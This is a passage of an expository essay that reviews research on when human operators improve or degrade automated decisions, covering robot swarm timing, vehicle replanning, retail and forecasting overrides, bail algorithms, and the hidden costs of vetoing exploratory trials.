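Participants also had to balance keeping the robots together against getting them to agree on a heading. The spacing rules kept the swarm together but interfered with consensus, because a robot moving to correct its spacing misleads its neighbours about its heading. Among participants who used the rules least, 74% of heading commands reached consensus, but their swarms covered less ground. Those who used the rules most had better-connected swarms that strayed further from the ordered heading. The groups found similar numbers of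 targets.

### Calculating the best moment

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the idea mathematically. The version that co-author Sycara presents starts with a system's dynamics, one possible human command, a goal, and a measure of performance such as the time taken to reach the goal. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state makes performance worse than waiting would. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

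A swarm could reach a new goal sooner by continuing towards the old one. Suppose a swarm 100 metres across is gathering at a single point, and its width shrinks by a tenth every second. The operator now wants it to be 20 metres across, to within a metre. Under the new command, the swarm would close a tenth of the remaining gap between its width and 20 metres every second.

If the operator sends the command immediately, the gap is 80 metres and takes 42 seconds to close. If the operator waits ten seconds, the swarm reaches the new width after 36 seconds in total. Waiting 15 seconds is best, because by then the swarm has shrunk to 20.6 metres and the command only has to hold it there. Waiting 30 seconds is worse than not waiting. The swarm has by then shrunk to about 4 metres and has to spread out again, which brings the total to 57 seconds.

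Waiting helps here because the robots move faster when their goal is farther away, so they reach the desired width sooner by aiming for a single point than by aiming for that width directly. With these two commands, the operator could meet a 20-second deadline only by waiting. Sycara also reports that swarms can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays the command. In one of her examples, in which robots change formation in a room, the best time to give the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early.

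Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to send a command. Sycara describes the result as covering all stable linear time-invariant systems, meaning those that follow fixed linear rules and settle by themselves. The result is limited support for waiting, because a system needs only one neglect-benevolent state to qualify, and the proof does not establish how common such states are or how much time waiting would save.

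The benefit of waiting also depends on how the robots move. If the swarm in the example shrank at a constant speed, an immediate command would get it to 20 metres just as quickly as a later one. If the robots keep changing neighbours, the swarm does not follow fixed linear rules, so the calculation would be approximate at best.

### Can people find that moment?

An operator in the field would rarely have time to do this calculation by hand. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could learn to judge the timing instead. Participants redirected a swarm from one formation to another, and the researchers compared their timing with the calculated optimum. People learned to approximate the optimum, and showing them the robots' consensus variables could improve their performance.

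People in the 2015 experiment still made errors, almost always acting before the best time, according to Li, Nam and colleagues in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, a paper by some of the same researchers. Part of the difficulty may be visual. Sycara notes that people recognise a group by regularities such as a shared heading or speed, and robots switching between formations show few of these.

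Li and colleagues tested a computer aid for a related task, in which people planned a sequence of behaviours to take ten robots past obstacles to a goal. All 21 participants could plan by hand, and 11 could also enter how long each behaviour should last and ask an algorithm for the best sequence. Those 11 used the algorithm for only about a quarter of their sequences. Their robots' paths were not significantly shorter than the other group's, and they rated the system slightly less usable, though not significantly so.

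Frequent users of the aid produced shorter paths, but they chose how often to use it, so they may simply have been better at the task. The algorithm could take up to eight seconds to return a result, and it sometimes steered the swarm into a position where obstacles blocked the way to the goal. The limitation most relevant to waiting is that the aid chose which behaviours to use but not how long each should last, so it gave no help with timing, which people tended to get wrong in the earlier experiment.

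### How much power should the operator have?

An operator can also disturb a swarm by pushing too hard. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019), Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. Robots leave a central hub to look for sites and return to advertise what they find. Other robots then visit and judge the advertised sites themselves. When enough robots are assessing the same site, they begin to signal that the swarm should move there. Once every robot at the hub gives that signal, the whole swarm moves.

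The operator influences the search by placing beacons on a map. A weak beacon attracts most exploring robots that come near it. A strong beacon also draws some robots out from the hub, and those robots ignore any site outside its range. The weak beacon loses most of its effect once few robots are still exploring, but the strong one keeps some influence until the swarm decides.

The researchers simulated an operator who kept placing beacons on one site regardless of what the robots found. With strong beacons, this operator could make the swarm choose any site, however poor. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the operator. In another simulation, the operator did not know that the best site was surrounded by traps that destroyed robots. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots under strong beacons and at most 21% under weak ones.

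Ashcraft and colleagues' user study complicates the conclusion that designers should keep the operator's influence low. Each of the 36 participants worked with 100 simulated robots in three environments that made the best site hard to find. The map was accurate in one run, left out the best site and some others in another, and gave mostly wrong site qualities in another. All the beacons were strong. One group could have eight active at once, and another could have one. A third group could also have one, with software that limited how many robots each beacon could call out of the hub until others returned.

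| Runs in which the swarm chose the best site | Accurate map | Sites missing | Wrong qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon with limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

When their information was bad, the participants with the most influence over the swarm did best. With eight beacons and wrong site qualities, they found the best site in 11 of 12 runs, while a stubborn operator simulated under the same conditions had found it in none of 30. The participants tended to use their beacons to explore and check the map, which helped them discover that it was wrong.

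The software limiter raised the simulated stubborn operator's success from about a third of runs to just over half, but with real people it had the worst total of the three arrangements. Its designers had built it to restrain an operator who would not listen to the robots, and most participants did not behave like that.

These differences are less certain than they may look in the table. The amount of influence had no significant effect by itself, though its effect depended on the quality of the information. Among comparisons that used the same kind of map, the only significant difference was that eight beacons beat the limiter when the site qualities were wrong. The apparent advantage of one beacon over eight with an accurate map could be due to chance.

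The swarm failed to choose any site in 4 of 12 runs with an accurate map and eight beacons, but always chose a site with the same map and one beacon. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators sometimes placed so many beacons, or kept placing them on one site for so long, that the robots never met the conditions for a decision. This is perhaps the clearest example in these studies of people preventing a swarm from settling, although the researchers did not test what would have happened if the same operators had stopped.

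### When waiting does not help

A swarm can also fail to settle because the operator does too little. In some runs, the robots remained split between two sites of similar quality, and an operator with too little influence could not get them to choose one. The limiter seems to have made this problem worse. Pushing the swarm towards either site would have been better than waiting longer.

A swarm can also settle on a poor choice. In the user study's environments, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs without human help and in 60% of runs with human operators. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier version of the swarm in ten environments. In one, an average of 99.5% of the robots committed to the best site. In two others, only 8.8% and 3.3% did, while about 70% committed to a worse one. Those two environments had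 an adequate site near the hub and better ones farther away, near traps and obstacles. The robots found the nearby site easily and recruited others to it. An operator who waited for the robots to agree would have seen them settle on a worse site.

Crandall and colleagues give three reasons for an operator to influence a swarm: the mission has changed, the operator knows something that the robots cannot sense, or the designers tuned the robots for a different environment. They warn that an operator with too much control becomes a single point of failure, which a decentralised swarm is supposed to avoid. They suggest that the robots should weigh a command against what they find, so that one mistaken person cannot easily send them all into a trap.

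Recent experiments include more cases in which the operator has information that the robots lack. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), operators guided a swarm searching for a target and marked hazardous areas that the robots had no information about. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that classified green smoke as a resource until a human expert relabeled it as a toxic gas fire. If no robot has the right information, averaging their estimates will not produce it, so the operator gains nothing by waiting for them to agree.

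An operator can also command a swarm less often by delegating more of the work. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen in 90 seconds, using a robot that worked like a sheepdog. In one condition, participants steered the robot continuously with a joystick. In the other, they chose commands such as circling left or driving the flock forward, and the robot planned its own path. With the commands, participants penned about 20 animals, compared with about 10 with the joystick, and reported a lower workload.

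Yadav and colleagues did not vary the waiting time, so that result does not show that people should wait longer between commands. The robot's built-in herding skill could explain the whole improvement. The robot automatically stayed outside the flock and pushed from behind, while people with a joystick had to work out these tactics. Even so, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two methods. One complained that the robot sometimes circled the flock too tightly and wanted a button to widen the arc.

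## Do human overrides improve automated plans?

An operator who leaves the planning to software still has to decide whether to accept each plan. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested what people add when they change some of these plans. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. Together, the vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

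### How the vehicles bid for tasks

The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, such as searching an area or following a target, and the vehicles divide those tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids the amount a task would add to its own plan's score. Suppose a search would raise the boat's score from 40 to 52 and the fixed-wing drone's from 30 to 49. The boat bids 12 and the drone bids 19, so the drone gets the search. The vehicles exchange bids and repeat the process until no two claim the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second.

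Adding one task can change what several vehicles do. If the operator adds an urgent task close to the drone, the drone has less time for the search. Its bid for the search may then fall below 12, and the boat would take over.

The software could produce a new plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers held most of these back and prompted the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a sound and a green button. Pressing the button showed the current plan next to the proposed one. The operator could accept the proposal, keep the current plan, or ask the software to fit in other tasks. No new plan took effect without approval, which corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Operators could also add a search task at any time if they thought the vehicles were neglecting part of the map. Each operator completed three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval.

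### The nine who replanned when prompted

The researchers asked the 31 participants to look at new plans when the software prompted them, but only nine consistently did. The others ignored the prompts or followed only some of them, and performed significantly worse. In a separate analysis, Cummings, Clare and Hart report in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010) that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans raised their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

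Those operators may have replanned so often because their missions were already going badly. Ignoring the prompts was their own choice, so the association does not prove that rapid replanning hurt their performance. More frequent prompts led to a higher workload and worse performance, and this is better evidence because the researchers controlled how often the prompts came.

*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports a follow-up experiment in which 29 operators had a dial to set the time between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. In sessions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time. They could have slowed the prompts down, but in 12 of the 29 sessions they never touched the dial. Operators destroyed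 the largest number of hostile targets in sessions that began with prompts every 45 seconds.

Too much replanning does not fully explain these results, because operators looked at new plans about equally often on average, whichever interval they started with. Extra prompts may have distracted them even when they did not respond, though the experiment did not test this. The best replanning rate may also depend on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reports that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well.

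Operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between replans, just as people redirecting robot swarms tended to act before the best time. Operators' trust in the software also affected their performance. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) found that frequent gamers performed 10% better when he primed them to trust the software less rather than more.

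### Against an operator who accepted everything

The nine operators replanned when prompted, but they changed about 30% of the plans the software proposed. To see whether their involvement helped, Cummings and colleagues had another person play a perfectly obedient operator, who accepted every plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search task.

| Measure | The nine operators compared with the obedient one |
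|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference |

People helped with searching because the vehicles could not plan far ahead. A vehicle with spare time planned only the next four points on its path, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with length. If it can go in eight directions from each point, there are 4,096 four-point paths and almost 17 million eight-point paths. A person looking at the map can see a large unsearched area well beyond that range and send a vehicle there.

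Tracking depended more on fast, precise calculation, and the software already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Neutralising a target followed fixed rules, so there was little in the plan to improve. Once the operator marked a target as hostile, the armed drone shadowed it until the operator approved a strike.

The obedient operator's vehicles searched more ground when the prompts came less often, though the overall effect of the interval on area searched was not significant. Cummings and colleagues think this was because the vehicles searched when they had no other task, and each new plan could give them one. The auction finishes in under a second, so it had plenty of time to settle even at the shortest interval. Longer intervals may have helped by giving the vehicles more time to carry out a plan.

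The researchers selected the nine operators after the experiment because they had performed better than the other 22, so the sample overstates how well operators typically perform. Suppose the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator, who accepted every plan, and the other 22 found 20% fewer. On average, all 31 would then have done about as well as the obedient operator. The comparison shows what cooperative operators can achieve, but not what an organisation would gain by letting everyone change plans.

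One person was also the operator in all 27 sessions of the obedient condition. That person made no planning decisions, which limits the effect of individual skill, but presumably still had to identify targets and approve strikes. Because the obedient operator never added a search task, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing a proposed plan from the effect of giving the vehicles a new goal. Some or most of the extra targets could have come from the new goals. The planner ran on a Pentium 4 desktop. A modern planner could look further ahead, which might reduce the human advantage in searching.

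### Overrides based on private information

A person can also improve a plan by using private information, meaning facts that the software does not have. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this with a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software identified underperforming parts and recommended removing them from particular stores. It based its demand forecasts on local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history, among other data. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts on sale.

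George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer's 12-month experiment with more than 30,000 parts. The retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. The overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for new parts, but most of the parts were established or in decline, so the losses on those outweighed the gains.

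New parts have little or no sales history for the software to use, but buyers can learn about demand from the original manufacturers, whom they often talk to, sometimes over a drink. These manufacturers learn which parts are in demand before other retailers sell many of them, because owners usually take cars under warranty to dealers, who buy parts from the original manufacturer. The researchers learned about the conversations in interviews but did not vary who had access to the information, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

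A retailer could keep most of the benefit by limiting which decisions buyers can override. Suppose new parts account for 5% of profit and overrides raise profit on those parts by 23%. For total profit to fall by 5.77%, overrides must reduce profit on the other parts by about 7.3%. If the retailer allowed overrides only on new parts, total profit would rise by about 1.2%.

These buyers were deciding only whether to keep parts that the software had marked for removal. People may be particularly bad at letting go of old products, so other kinds of override may not cause similar losses. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report a later experiment with a different kind of override. Buyers at a chain of spare-parts shops could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and their changes raised profitability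 by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

New products alone probably cannot explain that gain, so buyers seem to have improved decisions about established products too. Only 521 of the 17,476 products listed in the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues were new. If each product counted equally in the average, the new ones would have had to become about 165% more profitable to produce the whole gain.

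In the first experiment, the buyer replaced the software's decision, while in the second, the buyer corrected one of its inputs and left the algorithm to calculate what to stock. A dispatcher could also correct an input by telling the scheduler that a road has closed instead of picking an ambulance herself. The scheduler would then take the closure into account for every crew. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, so they cannot show that correcting inputs is generally better than overriding decisions.

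People also override software for reasons other than private information. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarises a study at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were highly uncertain. Managers could make forecasts worse when they were responding to pressure from others or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on never running out of stock has a reason to order too much whatever the forecast.

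### Large corrections and small ones

Demand planners, who prepare a company's sales forecasts, routinely change the forecasts their software produces. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies and found that planners adjusted them too often. The fuller analysis in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse.

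Both results make sense if planners only occasionally know something important that the software doesn't. Suppose a shop's software forecasts sales correctly on average in ordinary weeks, but does not account for a promotion that adds 50 sales every tenth week. In ordinary weeks, the planner makes small changes that are no better than guesses, with a standard deviation of 5. Each one adds 25 to the expected squared error. In the promotion week, the software is off by 50, a squared error of 2,500. The planner estimates the promotion's effect with a standard deviation of 15, which reduces the expected squared error to 225.

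Over ten weeks, the nine small changes add 225 and the large one removes 2,275, for a net improvement of 2,050. The planner's changes therefore help on average, even though nine out of ten do harm. A manager would lose the whole improvement by banning all changes, and about a tenth of the possible 2,275 by approving them all.

The size of a change is useful here only as a sign that the planner has a definite reason for it. A rule that blocked every change below 20 sales would help this planner, but the planner could easily evade it by making bigger guesses, which would do more damage. It would be better to ask what the planner knows that the software does not.

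Planners' upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and they were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. Planners who lower a forecast may have overcome their optimism because of real news, such as the loss of a customer.

According to Fildes and Goodwin, planners may also change a forecast because the previous one was badly wrong. If that error was due to chance, changing the forecast is the same mistake as moving Deming's funnel after every drop.

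The forecasting evidence is observational, since planners chose which forecasts to change, and they may have picked the ones where they expected to do well. Still, the researchers could compare both the original and the adjusted forecasts with actual sales. In most studies of overrides, that comparison isn't possible. For example, when a dispatcher sends a different ambulance, nobody sees how the original choice would have turned out.

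### When the software only advises

In some studies of people and algorithms, the person makes the decision from the start, so the studies do not test overrides directly. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2026) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers had minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to a reported family. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care within two years. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

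Children whose cases went to teams with access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Teams seem to have used the score to decide what to discuss. In their notes, they paid more attention to facts that the score did not capture, such as family structure and recent changes at home. The benefits were largest in complicated cases.

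Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how much danger a child was in. Suppose one child has a 30% risk of harm that an investigation would reduce to 28%, and another has a 15% risk that it would reduce to 7%. A tool that ranks children by risk puts the first child higher, but an investigator would do more good by visiting the second. The tool predicts risk, but the agency wants to reduce it, and a worker who passes over the higher score is correcting for that difference.

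The control group had no algorithm, so the trial shows that access to the score improved human decisions, but not whether human discretion improved the algorithm's. Testing that would have required letting the algorithm decide alone for some families, which would have been neither legal nor practical. The researchers simulated this instead and estimated that workers with the score would do better than the score alone. That estimate is weaker evidence than the trial because it depends on what would have happened to children under decisions that nobody made.

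*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a field experiment with a similar limitation, in which salespeople at an aluminium retailer could see a model's price and adjust their own. The researchers trained a separate model on each salesperson's past prices. Seeing the model's price raised profits on those quotes by 11% compared with quotes priced without it. The model had less information about the customer than the salesperson did, but it had the advantage of applying the salesperson's usual pricing rule without day-to-day variation. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated that using the model's price alone would have been more profitable in most but not all cases.

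That result casts doubt on the assumption that experienced people depart from a rule for good reasons. Some of the salespeople's departures probably reflected knowledge of a customer, but many seem to have been noise. An organisation can test this by building a simple model of its own experts' decisions and checking whether the experts do better when they depart from it.

Adding a person to an AI system has often made the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse when the AI was better than the person, and to do better when the person was better than the AI. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, the kind most relevant to overrides.

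Comparing a human-AI pair with its better member is a demanding test. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system 80%, and the pair 77%, the experiment counts as a loss even though the AI helped the person. But an overseer deciding whether to override the AI needs to know how the pair's 77% compares with the AI's 80%, and in this example the overrides do more harm than good. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the average may not apply to newer systems.

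Grimon and Mills consider their trial consistent with the meta-analysis because the social workers had information the score lacked and understood what went into it. Someone who doesn't know which facts the software has already used may count them twice. If a scheduler has already allowed for heavy traffic and a dispatcher then sends a nearer crew because of it, the override adds only a second, probably less accurate estimate of the traffic's effect.

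### Immediate results and later ones

Most of these researchers measured how a decision turned out, but not whether it helped people or software make better decisions later. For each study, the table gives an example of a later effect that the study did not settle.

| Study | What the researchers measured | A later effect they did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues | Search, tracking and neutralisation within ten-minute sessions | Whether corrections could improve the planner's next mission |
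| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Profitability during a 12-month trial | Whether sales of the parts that buyers kept improved the software's later forecasts |
| Fildes and colleagues | The accuracy of each forecast before and after adjustment | Whether planners made better adjustments after seeing the results |
| Grimon and Mills | Investigations and children's later hospital admissions | Whether a score retrained on the workers' new decisions would be better or worse |

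A long trial does not fill this gap by itself. Kesavan and Kushwaha followed profits for a year, and a hospital admission can come long after the decision to investigate. Both studies measured the consequences of human decisions, but a learning system could also have drawn useful or harmful lessons from them. An override might lower profit this year but provide data that raises it next year. It might also raise profit while hiding a fault that someone should fix.

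Designers can look for repeated corrections in a record of overrides and use them to improve software, even if the software does not learn. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets. Managers consistently changed the orders that the software recommended. Their incentives may have differed from the software's goal of minimising cost, or they may have noticed costs that it left out. The researchers looked for patterns in the changes and used them to devise a better ordering method.

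At the car-parts retailer, an override could also produce information. If a store keeps a part that the software recommended removing, the part's later sales show whether removing it would have been a mistake, and the store would not have those sales to learn from if it had followed the software.

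## What is lost when a trial decision is overridden?

The car-parts buyers' overrides could produce information, but overriding a trial blocks the information that the trial was meant to provide.

Suppose a parcel company's software chooses when to attempt deliveries in one neighbourhood. Morning attempts find someone at home 60% of the time. Nobody has tried evenings there, so the company treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. The software proposes an evening attempt for the next parcel, and the depot manager can veto it.

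For that one parcel, the manager is right to prefer the morning. The evening attempt has 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 fewer expected successes. But its result also changes the estimate of the evening success rate used for later parcels. If every rate was equally likely at first, the estimate after *k* successes in *n* attempts is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The first attempt is equally likely to succeed, which raises the estimate from one half to two thirds, or to fail, which lowers it to one third.

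Suppose the software tries one evening delivery and then keeps whichever option looks better. After a failure, it goes back to mornings. After a success, it switches to evenings, and each later parcel gains 2/3 − 0.6, or 1/15 of a success, on average. Since the trial succeeds half the time, it adds an average of 1/30 of a success for each later parcel. Three later parcels make up for the 0.1 lost on the trial itself. In a series of 100 parcels, 99 come after the trial, so the company gains an average of 99/30 − 0.1 = 3.2 successes.

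After one success, there is still a 36% chance that evenings are worse than mornings. More trials reduce this risk, but each adds another 0.1 to the loss.

| Evening trials before choosing | Expected cost of the trials | Gain per later parcel | Net gain over 100 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 4.7 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.067 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.074 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.078 | −1.1 |

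The best number of trials to fix in advance is seven. Knowing the exact evening rate from the start would add only 0.08 successes per parcel, so a manager has good reason to object to the fiftieth trial.

Software can do better by deciding after each result whether to continue a trial than by following a schedule fixed in advance. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes a method that keeps trying both options until one looks better with high confidence. In the worst case, its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, while the loss from a fixed schedule grows with the two-thirds power. With a hundred times as many decisions, the loss would be about 10 times as large with this method and about 22 times as large with a fixed schedule. A manager who dislikes wasteful trials might do better to ask for software that ends them early than to veto them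 one at a time.

### A loss that nobody sees

A single veto does little harm if the software proposes the trial again, because postponing it by one parcel loses 1/30 of a success. The manager loses the whole 3.2 only if she vetoes the trial every time. She may well do so, because each veto leaves the estimate for the evening attempt at 50%, as unpromising as before. As Slivkins points out, an option that looks worse on sparse evidence may remain untried forever.

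Her record gives her no reason to stop vetoing trials. After each veto, a morning attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and nobody finds out how the evening would have gone. If she lets trials through, she sees half of them fail. She is also probably right about evenings, since there is a 60% chance they are worse than mornings. The veto is still a mistake, because the company can drop a bad option after one parcel and keep a good one for the other 99.

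Researchers use the term "selective-labels problem" for cases where a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of a bank that must make a loan to see whether the applicant repays it. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes the same problem in medical testing, child welfare and hiring, among other fields.

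### Judges and the people they detained

Researchers have studied selective labels most closely in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US, where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommends release or detention. Judges often override the recommendation. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

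If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, court records show what happened next. If the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. A judge who detains too many people therefore sees few of her own mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues estimated some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges. The court assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose three judges see similar people with low risk scores. The first releases 70% of them, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. The second releases 80%, and 13% commit misconduct. The third releases 90%, and 14% do. Extending this trend suggests a misconduct rate of 15% if a judge released everyone. The people the first judge released account for 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 of those 15 percentage points. The other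 6.6 must come from the 30% she detained, so about 22% of them would have committed misconduct. If the people with higher scores whom she released had a worse rate than that, she would have done better to follow the algorithm.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who preferred to detain more people would not look less accurate. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat it, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked.

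The less accurate judges also reacted strongly to failures they could see. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more of the low-risk people who came before them next. Misconduct at a given release rate did not detectably change. One would expect this reaction from people who see the harm from releasing someone but not the result of detaining someone unnecessarily.

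The algorithm recommended release because it predicted a low risk, not as an experiment, so the study measures the hidden results of overrides rather than the value of trials. The estimates also depend on extending the line to defendants whom no judge released, although several other ways of extending it gave similar results.

Most overseers could not repeat this analysis. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new system usually come from the decision process it is meant to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the problem that a judge may act on facts missing from the record. Analysts can then calculate only a range for some measures of the algorithm's error. To get a precise estimate, they must assume that cases with the same recorded facts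 are equally likely to have a given outcome, whether or not that outcome is observed. Every type of case must also have some chance of release.

A parcel company could deliberately meet both conditions by running a random tenth of the trials its manager wanted to veto. The results would show how good her vetoes were. A court could hardly do this with people it believed to be dangerous.

### When the veto is right

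The gain of 3.2 successes depends on a long series of similar decisions. If the company will close the route after two more parcels, the manager should veto the trial, because the trial needs three parcels to break even.

A changing neighbourhood can also limit how many later parcels benefit from the trial. Suppose that before each one there is a one-in-four chance that residents' habits change so much that the result no longer applies. The result then stays useful for three parcels on average, so even an endless series would only break even. This assumes the software detects the change and returns to morning deliveries. If it doesn't, it could keep delivering in the evening because of an old success, long after evenings have become the worse choice.

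A trial is also wasted on software with a frozen policy, unless a person records the result and changes the schedule. If the system does keep learning, a veto deprives it of the trial's result and may also teach it the wrong lesson.

Sometimes the information is available without a trial. In Herrmann's pump example, the operator can look up old cases in which the software correctly predicted a failure and check, without risking a pump, whether it would still have raised the alarm at a higher threshold. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) mentions learning from existing records as one way to handle limits on exploration in high-stakes decisions. But past data help only if they include the option in question, and a depot whose manager has always vetoed evening deliveries has no records of any.

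Ordinary variation between cases can also provide the information a trial would. If roadworks sometimes make a new bridge look like the fastest route, an ambulance scheduler will collect travel times for it without ever sending a crew on a route that looks worse. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that when cases vary enough, an algorithm that always chooses the best-looking option performs almost as well as any other. Without enough variety, it can do badly. The proof also assumes that the same linear rule links every option's features to its results.

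A missed parcel goes back to the depot, but some failures cannot be undone. If the evening trial carried a 1% chance of a disaster as bad as 400 failed deliveries, the expected loss would rise by 4 failed deliveries, more than the gain of 3.2. The trial is even less worthwhile if the disaster ends the series, as when a robot tests a route and falls off it, because no later decisions remain to benefit from the lesson.

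### Who pays for the trial?

The parcel company bears the losses from its trials and also collects the gains. If the 100 decisions were instead treatments for 100 different patients, the first patient would give up 0.1 expected successes and get nothing back, while each of the other 99 would gain 1/30 of an expected success. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

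Minimising the total loss from exploration can also concentrate this burden on people who are already badly off. Suppose the current treatment works for 60% of patients in group A and 80% in group B, and both groups could try a new treatment with an expected success rate of 50%. Each trial loses 0.1 successes on average in group A and 0.3 in group B, so a system that minimises the total loss will run all its trials on group A. Similarly, a scheduler testing a twelve-minute route would add the least delay in a district where ambulances already take eleven minutes.

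Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show that under broad conditions, policies that minimise total loss in the long run can leave one group no better off than if it had learned alone, while another group learns from its trials without sharing the losses. They propose a compromise based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. They calculate how much each group gains from sharing information compared with learning alone, and choose the policy that maximises the product of those gains, so a policy that leaves any group with no gain scores zero. On data for warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, the method balanced the gains across race and age groups with only a small increase in total loss.

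Sharing the burden of a trial does not settle whether anyone should have to bear it. The case for trials is that vetoing them also harms people. If nobody tries the new treatment, the 99 later patients together lose 3.3 expected successes, although no one can tell which patients would have recovered. Medicine already accepts some research that offers participants no direct benefit. In human challenge studies, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and the expected benefits go mainly to society. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) requires the potential benefits to outweigh the risks to both participants and society, and also considers harm to people outside the study.

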